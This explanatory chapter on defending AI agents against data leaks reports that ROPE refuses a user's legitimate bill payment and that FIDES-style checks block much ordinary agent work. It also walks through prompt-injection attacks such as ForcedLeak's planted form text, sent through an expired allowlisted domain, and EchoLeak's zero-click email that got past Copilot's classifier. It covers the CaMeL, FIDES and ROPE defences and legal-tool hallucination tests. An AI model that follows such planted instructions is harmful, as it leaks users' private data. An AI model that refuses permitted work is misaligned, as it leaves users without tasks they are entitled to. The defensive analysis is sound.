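When Codex runs on a user's own computer, turning on the network gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a proxy with its own domain list. The proxy blocks every domain the user hasn't allowed, and deny rules override allow rules. Codex also looks up each domain's IP address and blocks domains that lead to private machines. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* acknowledges that the address can change after this check, and recommends a further limit at a lower level of the network for anyone who expects attackers to exploit this.

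OpenAI's own staff work under a stricter policy, described in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). It allows expected domains, such as the company's own, blocks a site where anyone can post text, and requires approval for any other domain. To reduce prompts, a second model reviews requests to go outside the sandbox and can approve them if the risk is low or the user has clearly authorised the action. Like Claude Code's auto mode, this replaces a human reviewer tired by repeated prompts with a model that will sometimes be wrong.

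### Why OpenAI rejected lists of trusted sites for ChatGPT

ChatGPT reads web pages to answer questions on any subject, so nobody can list in advance the sites it will need. It can also access private material, including the conversation and any accounts the user has connected. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains why the company decided against a list of trusted sites and what it does instead.

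An agent can leak private information through a URL, the full address of a page. A URL can contain extra text after the site's name, and the site receives all of it. Planted text can lead an agent to request a URL containing private information, such as the user's email address or a document's title, which the site's owner can then read in the server's log. The request may happen in the background, when ChatGPT loads an image or previews a link, so the user sees nothing unusual. In an experiment in *Silent Egress* (2026), safety checks on the agent's visible answer missed 95% of successful leaks of this kind.

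OpenAI has two objections to allowing only well-known sites. First, many legitimate sites have links that redirect the browser to another site. If the check covers only the first domain, a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. Second, people visit far more sites than any list could cover. A strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless pages, and users would learn to click through them, as programmers with approval fatigue do.

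OpenAI therefore asks whether an exact URL was already public, and no longer whether the site is trustworthy. The argument has five steps:

1. When an agent requests a URL, the website receives the full URL and can record it.
2. An attacker who can influence the agent may get it to request a URL that contains private data.
3. OpenAI has a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the URLs it finds, and this crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
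4. A URL that the crawler has recorded therefore existed independently of the user's conversation, and is much less likely to contain private data from it.
5. So the agent can request a recorded URL automatically with little risk that the text of the URL will leak anything about the user.

If the URL is not in the crawler's index, ChatGPT either looks for another source or shows the user the URL with a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

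Matching the exact URL deals with the redirect problem. A redirecting link with a user's email address attached would never have appeared on the public web, so it isn't in the index, however reputable the site. The rule also doesn't require anyone to judge which sites deserve trust, because it checks only whether the crawler has visited that exact address, whether it's on an obscure blog or a famous site.

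The third step is a claim about how OpenAI runs its crawler, and outsiders can't easily check it. The fourth is only probable, as OpenAI acknowledges. For example, the crawler may have recorded a private link that somebody posted on a public page.

The fifth step has a subtler gap, because the agent's choice among recorded URLs can reveal private data even if none of the URLs contains any. An attacker with many pages in the index could learn a little from which of them the agent opens. With n pages to choose from, one request can convey at most log₂ n bits. For 1,000 pages that is about 10 bits, or roughly two letters. A made-up URL could carry a whole sentence, so the rule makes leaks much slower but doesn't stop them.

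OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this gap, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red. The post suggests preventing the agent from requesting the same URL twice in one session, or saving the first response and reusing it. Either change would make the remaining leak harder to exploit. Despite the gap, the post calls the rule a significant improvement.

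He reported the original leak to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw, fixed it that May. OpenAI introduced its first check on URLs in December 2023, but he later found ways around it, and the apps for Apple's computers and phones didn't have it. Every team at OpenAI has to know about the check and build it into each new feature, he points out, so complete mediation fails if even one team forgets.

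### What the public-URL rule leaves open

The rule protects the user from one kind of leak. OpenAI states that it doesn't guarantee that a page's content is true or that the page contains no misleading or harmful instructions. The crawler records false pages as readily as accurate ones, so a URL's presence in OpenAI's index is not evidence of the page's quality. Some systems use lists of domains for a different purpose, to select reliable evidence.

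Users still have to judge some links, because new pages and links made for one person, such as an invitation to a shared document, are unlikely to be in the index. People may read the warnings about these links if the warnings are rare, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they appear. The rule would be of limited use to a programming agent, whose requests often carry data outside the URL, so Codex also needs its domain list.

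OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why the company wants a check that works even when an attack has fooled the model. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and the employer can't train workers to spot every lie, so it limits how much each worker can refund. Prompt injections increasingly resemble this deception. One email attack that researchers reported in 2025 looked like an ordinary message about a company restructuring, and in tests it worked on ChatGPT half the time. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss such attacks because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

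The URL check applies in OpenAI's Atlas browser and in Deep Research, a feature that reads many web pages to write a report. OpenAI says that in most of the attacks it knows of, the model refuses, so the check isn't needed.

### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who need stronger protection. At first it was available only to organisations, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) names executives and security teams as the intended users. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and smaller business accounts.

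The mode turns off features through which data could leave:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only |
| Images from the web | Not available |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off |
| Files the user uploads | Still available |
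| Image generation and memory | Still available |

The mode still allows some web browsing. ChatGPT reads copies of pages that OpenAI saved earlier and sends no request to the website itself. An attacker can still plant text in a page and may fool the model into requesting a particular URL, but the request never leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server doesn't receive it. This also closes the gap in the public-URL rule, since the attacker can't see which page the agent chose.

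Saved pages can be out of date or missing, so the mode is a poor choice for checking today's news or a share price. Users also lose Deep Research and agent mode, two of the main reasons to use an agent instead of a plain chatbot. Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient but leaves the decision to someone who may be in a hurry.

Apps that connect ChatGPT to outside services are harder to deal with. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to these services and any changes to them that conflict with its protections. In large organisations, some important work depends on the apps, so the mode doesn't turn them all off, and administrators choose which actions to allow. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. If ChatGPT can write to a document that outsiders can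 read, an attacker can collect data there without any web request. OpenAI recommends against letting even a trusted app write anything unless the administrator can confirm that outsiders won't see it. Reading through a trusted app creates no record that outsiders could see, but it gives the agent more private data that could leak some other way.

OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every data leak. Data could still leak through apps that administrators allow, unforeseen combinations of features, or undiscovered techniques. The mode also doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file can't easily send the user's data anywhere, but it can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

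The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes the mode because its limits are deterministic and don't rely on an AI model that an attacker could also fool. Like the Frontier Model Forum, he traces the danger to the combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. He thinks the last is by far the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. This last point is more convincing for people who mainly want ChatGPT to work on uploaded files than for those who want it to book a flight.

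Willison also concluded that if Lockdown Mode is necessary for robust protection, ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a sufficiently determined attacker. OpenAI describes the mode as unnecessary for most users, and its head of security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the loss of features is worthwhile for people at higher risk. The two positions are compatible, since most people are unlikely to attract a determined attacker. But someone with medical records or a company's accounts in ChatGPT may not realise that the default settings are meant for people at lower risk.

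OpenAI's other announcement that day supports Willison's reading. The company began putting an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features that connect to the network, including Codex's internet setting, and said the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks these features introduce. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a developer who turns it on in ChatGPT still has to restrict Codex separately.

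## Company records that outsiders can write to: Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Limits on connections matter most when an agent reads text from strangers, who write much of what companies keep in their own systems. Customers fill in forms, and anybody can send an email. An agent that works on customer records or mailboxes reads this text alongside private data. In 2025, researchers showed that a stranger's text could make Salesforce and Microsoft agents leak private data.

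### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and leads (potential customers). Its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work on these records. Its Web-to-Lead feature provides a form for public web pages, where people such as conference visitors can leave their details. The customer database stores whatever they type.

Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found that the form also let strangers give instructions to the agent. It named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and the details became public that September. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker first submitted the form with instructions planted in its description field. These took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce to process the new lead. The agent then followed the attacker's instructions as well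 as the employee's, looked up private data about leads, and sent it out in a request for an image on an outside server.

Salesforce allowed images to load only from a list of permitted domains. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5. Willison recounts that the researchers registered it and received lead data in their server's logs. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that a real attack would probably have gone unnoticed, because the data went to a domain that Salesforce had trusted.

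Salesforce's design relied on two assumptions that failed here. The first was that a record was safe for the agent to read because it was in the company's own database, although a stranger had written it. The second was that a domain on the allowlist still belonged to the company that owned it when it was approved. If Salesforce had kept the domain, the planted text would still have misled the agent, but the image request would have gone to Salesforce. The expired domain would have done no harm in this case if strangers had been unable to write to the database.

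### What Salesforce repaired

Salesforce regained the domain and corrected its list. Since 8 September 2025, it has also enforced a list called Trusted URLs for its agents, which blocks links to any domain that the customer's administrator hasn't approved. These changes limit where data can be sent, but text from the form still enters the database. Salesforce describes Trusted URLs as protection for cases where a prompt injection has already succeeded. Noma therefore advises customers to search their existing leads for unusual instructions and to check what people type into the form.

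Administrators still have to maintain the list, because they now add domains for feedback forms, documentation and other services, and any of these can expire too. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that one entry can cover every subdomain of a site, and that an entry applies throughout the customer's Salesforce system, not only to its agents. An administrator who adds a site so that one agent can show its images therefore also approves it for the rest of that system.

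A newer Salesforce product, Agentforce Coworker, removes all links until an administrator approves their domains. That is a good default, but Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses docs.google.com as its example, and anyone can create a document there. Approving that domain allows links to strangers' documents as well as the company's own. Approving github.com for a programming agent has a similar effect.

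In August 2025, after Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce but before Noma published it, Salesforce also made its agents ask for confirmation before cancelling an order, resetting a password or changing a customer's contact details. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* gives prompt injection as the reason but doesn't mention ForcedLeak. Confirmation makes it harder for planted text to change records, but it probably wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, in which the agent only read records and requested an image.

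### EchoLeak and the incoming email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files, which it finds through RAG. Because it can retrieve incoming email, a stranger can add to its source material by sending a message. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot leak private data from its prompt. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

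ForcedLeak required an employee to ask the agent about the hostile record. EchoLeak needed no particular action by the user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, so security researchers call it a "zero-click" flaw. Even employees who had never opened the email, or would have recognised it as suspicious, were vulnerable. The recipient's judgment gives some protection against ordinary phishing, but Copilot read this message on the recipient's behalf.

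Microsoft already had defences at several points along this path. Those listed in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* include a classifier that looks for planted instructions and a step that removes outside links from Copilot's answers. The attack got past both. Several layers are much safer than one only if an attacker who gets past one layer is still likely to fail at the next, and an attacker who can try many messages can look for one that gets past them all.

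Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, before the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 but no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. ForcedLeak scored 9.4. These scores rate how much harm a flaw could cause, not whether either company's customers lost data.

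The head of Aim Labs later described ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak and called such flaws endemic to agents that use RAG. He has an interest in saying so, since his company found the earlier one, but the two paths do match closely:

| | ForcedLeak | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Where the stranger writes | A public web form | An email |
| Where the text is stored | The customer database | The employee's mailbox |
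| When the model reads it | When an employee asks about the lead | When Copilot retrieves the email |
| What could leak | Records of leads | Anything in Copilot's prompt |
| How it could leave | A request for an image | A web address containing the data |

### Harmless tools in a dangerous combination

Willison (2025) says in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen this kind of leak in a dozen products. He calls the combination behind it (private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out) the "lethal trifecta". He later applied the same description to ForcedLeak.

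An administrator who approves tools one at a time can easily miss this combination. In Salesforce, a tool for looking up leads seems safe because the data stays inside the company, a public form seems safe because it only collects information, and an image in an answer hardly counts as a tool. Each could pass a careful review. The danger comes from giving one agent all three, because text from the form can then determine which records the agent looks up and what it puts in the image's address.

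A reviewer can check whether an agent has all three of Willison's abilities by noting which ones each tool provides. Checking every combination of tools would take far too long, since an agent with 20 tools has 1,140 sets of three. The check has to include features that people don't usually think of as tools, such as displaying images.

In late 2025, Meta turned this idea into a design rule called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, because it also covers an agent that deletes records or makes payments without sending data to anyone.

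A company could follow the rule by having one session read new leads without access to the rest of the database, and another session work on the rest without reading the forms. This would stop a leak like ForcedLeak, but the agent couldn't compare a new lead with existing customers, which is an obvious request from a salesperson. An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. For example, one that reads strangers' text and can edit records might ruin those records, even if it has nothing private to leak.

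### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

The Rule of Two treats a whole session as exposed once the agent reads a stranger's text. A finer approach is to track the provenance of each piece of data, meaning where it came from and who could have written it. The agent can then have all three abilities, as long as untrusted text doesn't decide how it uses them.

CaMeL, a 2025 research system by Debenedetti and colleagues, who also made AgentDojo, works this way. It draws on Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, while a second model processes that text but has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of this pattern.

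In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records the source of every value. Suppose a salesperson writes, "Send our price list to the person who filled in the latest form." The request would go through these steps:

1. The planning model reads only that sentence. It writes a program that fetches the latest lead, extracts an email address from it, fetches the price list and emails the list to the address.
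2. The interpreter fetches the lead and records that its text came from the public form.
3. The second model reads the lead and returns the email address. The interpreter records that the address came from the form too.
4. The interpreter fetches the price list and records that anyone may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which says that a document may go only to people who are allowed to read it. The price list is public, so the email goes out.

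Suppose the form contains an instruction to send the whole customer list to an outside address. The planning model never reads the form, so its program has no step that sends the list. The second model may be fooled, but it can't call a tool. At worst, it returns the wrong address and a public price list is sent to a stranger.

If the salesperson asks to send a confidential contract instead, step 5 stops the email, because an address from a public form isn't on the list of people who may read the contract. The email is stopped whether the address belongs to a thief or to the real customer. If it belongs to the real customer, somebody has to add the customer to the list or approve the email.

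The planning model also has to write a correct program before the agent has read anything. That is easy for the price list, but impossible for a request such as "do what John asks in his email", because the planning model doesn't know what John asked. This helps explain why, in the tests of ToolFence, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent. The developers of rival systems ran those tests and the ones below in which CaMeL did even worse, so someone who knew CaMeL better might have got better results from it.

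### The two kinds of label in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it. The confidentiality label shows who may read it. A public web page is untrusted and open to everyone, while a company's payroll is trusted and open to only a few people. An email from a customer can be both untrusted and confidential.

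When the agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES works out the labels of the result. If readers(x) is the set of people who may read x, and writers(x) the set who could have written it, then

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose Alice, Ben and Carol may read a contract, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read a note about the customer. Only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. But anyone who could change either document counts as a writer of the summary, because they could influence what it says.

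FIDES checks these labels before a tool call against two basic policies. One allows a call with serious consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other allows data to go out only if everyone who would receive it may read it:

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

Under the policy on readers, planted text can still trigger a call, but the data can go only to people who were already allowed to see it. The policy on trust stops planted text from triggering the call. With that policy alone, the agent could still send private data to an outsider, but only in response to trusted instructions, so Costa and colleagues treat such a transfer as intentional.

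FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model. It stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the model read a stranger's email directly, that email could influence everything the model did next, and the policy on trust would require FIDES to block every later payment or message. To keep the model as well informed as possible, FIDES hides only the data that would make the labels of the model's prompt more restrictive.

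### A request that depends on an email

Some tasks can't be done if the content of messages is completely hidden from the planning model. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read the three latest emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, to create the calendar event. The planning model has to find out whether there is a request before it can determine whether to create the event.

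FIDES first stores the emails in a variable. The planning model then has an isolated model, which has no tools, read them and determine whether they contain a request for a meeting. The software restricts the answer to "true" or "false". The planning model reads this answer and, if it is "true", has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into another variable. The planning model then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

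An attacker who writes one of the emails can influence the answer, but a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction to forward the inbox. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept a "true" or "false" from an untrusted email and still reject a sentence from the same email. The attacker can still make the agent create an unwanted meeting or fill in the wrong participants. To prevent this, an operator has to require trusted arguments as well, but then the agent can't complete this task.

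FIDES also allows a small leak through the agent's behaviour. If the agent books a meeting only when a confidential document mentions a merger, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the document, even though the agent shared none of its text. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every visible action after the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

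### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 20 against an agent with AgentDojo's tool filter, and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. Hiding untrusted data in variables was no better than filtering the tools, because the planning model could still inspect the variables. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with the policy checks on.

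That zero depends on how the researchers counted. AgentDojo's software scored three attacks on FIDES as successful, but the researchers reclassified all three after reviewing them by hand. The cases they don't count as successes include attacks that only change the wording of a text and messages that the policy permitted. This is reasonable for a test of the policies, but a user who receives a manipulated summary has still been misled.

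The checks prevented a lot of ordinary work. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, but that agent runs under the same checks (middle column). FIDES completed fewer tasks than the unprotected agent that most companies would otherwise use, by 16 to 46 percentage points depending on the setting.

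Banking and Slack tasks suffered most. This fits the researchers' classification, in which the right action depends on data the agent reads along the way in about 43% of those tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES is designed to block that. GPT-4o caused other failures by confusing variable names or by opening untrusted data it didn't need, which led the policy to block the rest of the task.

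A better model made fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled. More recent models would probably handle variables even better, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

Provenance tracking also takes time and money, since each question to the isolated model is an extra step. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Those that control the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent. The survey also criticises the usual benchmarks for consisting mostly of tasks that the user's request fully describes. Defences that keep outside text away from the agent score misleadingly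 well on such tasks, because the agent hardly needs that text.

### ROPE and the sources a user names

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the tasks in which the user wants the agent to rely on something it reads. It argues that a fixed line between trusted and untrusted sources can't suit every request. For example, an email from Lily is untrusted in most tasks, but if the user asks the agent to summarise a document that Lily shared and send her the summary, the agent should get the link and her address from her email.

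ROPE accepts a value for a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, only from a few kinds of source. It always accepts values from the user's request and account details. Depending on the task, it may also accept them from the user's own protected records, such as a log of past payments, or from messages from a sender the user named, provided the mail system has verified the sender's identity.

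Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. It sees no emails, files or web pages, so planted text can't affect its choice. Ordinary software then records the origin of everything the agent reads. It relies on information from the platform, such as the verified sender of an email, and never on what the text claims about itself. When the agent calls a tool that changes something, ROPE checks each argument that has such a rule:

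allowed values = {v : v appears whole in a text whose origin the rule accepts}

Because the match must be whole, a trusted email that mentions notevil.com doesn't make the check accept evil.com. The check doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording his instructions. His account number still comes from a source that the rule doesn't accept.

Unlike FIDES, ROPE doesn't hide anything from the agent. Ma and colleagues compared it with PFI, another system that hides untrusted data, on a request to send access keys to Alice Miller, whose address was in the user's inbox. PFI hid the address, so the agent made one up and sent the keys there, leaking them without any attacker involved. With ROPE, the agent read the right address in the inbox and completed the task.

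### How much ordinary work ROPE preserves

The main tests used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often have to change their plans because of what they read. With GPT-4o-mini, an undefended agent completed 46.7% of the tasks, and 49.6% of the attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of the tasks, and 0.3% of the attacks succeeded. It completed 18.3% of the tasks with DRIFT, 15.0% with PFI, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. Across four models, at most 0.3% of attacks on agents using ROPE succeeded.

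Attacks that adapted to the defence hardly changed ROPE's results, but they raised the success rate of attacks against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% with the model Qwen3-235B. ROPE also stopped every attack in a set from AgentLAB, the benchmark of long attacks on which ToolFence did badly. The two tests used different models, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but ToolFence may have done worse because it can grant new permissions during the task, whereas ROPE fixes its rules at the start.

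Choosing the rules well takes a strong model. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, which loosened the default rules twice. When they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, the new model loosened them 67 times and attack success rose to 5.8%. Ignoring every change that loosened a default brought attack success back to zero, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of the tasks with any of the cheaper models.

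Ma and colleagues also examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their standard tests. In 23 of them, the agent merely recommended the attacker's hotel in its answer. In 21, it put planted content in a message to someone the user had named, such as a phishing link in a note to a colleague. ROPE checks the recipient of a message but can't check free text in the same way. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to a source the attacker could write to.

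ROPE can also refuse work that the user clearly wanted. In one test without an attacker, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, and ROPE refused the payment because it could not verify who wrote the bill. ToolFence would make the payment, but it would also pay a thief who had edited the bill. Which mistake is worse depends on how often people tamper with bills and whether someone is available to approve the payments that ROPE refuses. A digital signature from the electricity company would let ROPE distinguish a genuine bill from an edited one, but few bills have a signature that an agent can check.

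### Where these checks would have missed the two leaks

FIDES and ROPE normally check tool calls, but in ForcedLeak the data left in a request for an image. If the software that displays the agent's answer loads the image automatically, the agent makes no tool call for either system to check. ROPE explicitly excludes harm that doesn't pass through a tool call. FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless by default, although Costa and colleagues note that an operator can apply its policies to answers too.

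Separating the two models would still have helped, because an isolated model that summarises a single hostile lead has no other leads to leak. But if the employee asks for a summary of this week's leads, the isolated model reads them all together, and the hostile one could get it to put the others' details in an image's address. An operator who uses provenance tracking therefore still needs a limit on outside links, such as Salesforce's, or has to treat every image and link in an answer as a message to whoever owns the domain.

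Both systems also assume that the tools themselves are honest. Neither would have caught the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent.

### Who assigns the labels

Every result above depends on the labels being correct from the start. Costa and colleagues marked a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear test of the policies, but a company can't know in advance where attacks will come from, so it has to work out who can write to each field of each system. For ForcedLeak, that would have meant noticing that a lead's description can come from a public form, which the people who set up the agent had overlooked or thought harmless.

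Confidentiality labels can be wrong too. FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely since. To save work, operators could have a classifier promote a document to "trusted" if it finds nothing suspicious. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. EchoLeak had already got past a classifier of this kind.

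Somebody also has to write ROPE's policies, which need a table of every tool that can change something and every argument that could do harm. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the table for the benchmarks, and the researchers reviewed it. ROPE doesn't protect any argument the table omits. Most companies' systems also don't yet give the agent the origin of each value. A customer record may contain one field typed by a stranger, another by a salesperson and a third copied from an old spreadsheet, with nothing to distinguish them. If the salesperson pastes a paragraph from a customer's email into her own notes, the database records her as the author.

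Even a perfect label describes only where a value came from. If the salesperson types a discount of 30% when she meant 13%, the record still has a trusted author, an authorised reader and an accurate history. It will pass every check, and the agent will quote the customer the wrong price.

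## Curated collections in law and medicine

Legal publishers employ people to look for errors in their collections, whereas a salesperson's typing error can stay in a customer record for years because nobody is responsible for finding it. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which together dominate legal research in the United States, maintain databases of statutes and court decisions, flag decisions that later courts have rejected, and publish guides written by lawyers. When an AI tool that answers from such a collection gets the law wrong, bad documents are unlikely to be the main cause.

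LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters introduced RAG tools between October 2023 and January 2024. LexisNexis promised linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". A hallucination is, loosely, something false that a model presents as fact. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), and the peer-reviewed version appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025.

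### The legal questions and the tools

The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions based on the tools' results. Eighty questions concern general law, including some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 have answers that depend on the time or place, such as whether employers in one federal court circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty ask for simple facts, such as who wrote a certain opinion. The other 22 contain a false premise. One of these asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

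In spring 2024, the researchers put the questions to three specialist tools. Lexis+ AI has access to LexisNexis's whole collection. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, searches cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only a library of about 90,000 guides and other resources that the company's lawyers write and edit. For comparison, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no documents to consult.

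Every answer was graded by hand. Another grader, who had seen only the written criteria, regraded a sample of 48 answers and reached the same overall verdict on 85% of them.

### Correct answers and grounded answers

Each answer received one grade for whether it was correct and, if it was, another for whether its citations supported it. The paper illustrates the grades with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

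| Answer | Correct? | Grounded? | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

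An answer counts as hallucinated if it is false or cites a source that doesn't support it. It seems right for lawyers that this includes true answers with bad citations, since a judge will want to read the cited case.

Computer scientists normally call an answer grounded if the retrieved text supports it. Magesh and colleagues also require the text to be law that applies to the question.

An answer can match a genuine document in a professionally edited database and still be wrong. During a trial run, Lexis+ AI was asked how courts assess restrictions on abortion. It described the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a later case that described *Casey*, rather than *Casey* itself, and no court had overturned the later case.

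Editors of a legal database can't delete overruled decisions the way a company can replace an outdated handbook page. Lawyers need those decisions to understand how the law developed, and newer decisions discuss them constantly. The tool therefore has to identify which decisions still apply.

### How often the tools were wrong

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
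|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column is calculated from the others by leaving out the incomplete answers, which changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the third column mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. Its small, carefully written library made it answer fewer questions, but when it did answer, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool.

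GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, a figure LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) repeats from the paper. All three specialist tools hallucinated less, so the companies were right that their products improved on a plain chatbot. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because the tools also differ from GPT-4 in other ways. The researchers had also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have encouraged it to guess.

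Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, 350 words on average compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include a mistake. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. If every stretch of text is equally likely to contain an error, a tool that errs in 21% of its 219-word answers would err in

1 − 0.79^(350/219) ≈ 31%

of answers as long as Westlaw's. The actual figure was 44%, so length accounts for less than half of the gap.

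### A real case cited for the opposite of its holding

One of Westlaw's wrong answers was about how much someone who obtained a loan by fraud must repay. The law subtracts the value of "any part" of the lost property that the victim has got back. According to the tool, a lender who receives the collateral, such as a house, has got back part of the loan money, and it cited the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Robers v. United States*.

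In *Robers*, the Court decided the opposite. The bank had lost money, so it got some of its loss back only when the house was sold, not when it received the house.

Suppose a bank lends a fraudster $200,000, takes over the house when it is worth $150,000, and later sells it for $120,000. The fraudster still owes $50,000 under the tool's version of the rule, but $80,000 under the real rule. A lawyer who relied on the tool would have given her client a figure that was $30,000 too low.

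The citation would pass most of the checks that a lawyer in a hurry might make. The case exists, the Supreme Court decided it, and it deals with this exact phrase in the same kind of dispute. A retriever could hardly have found a more relevant document, but the tool reported the opposite of what the Court decided, and the lawyer would have to read the decision to find that out.

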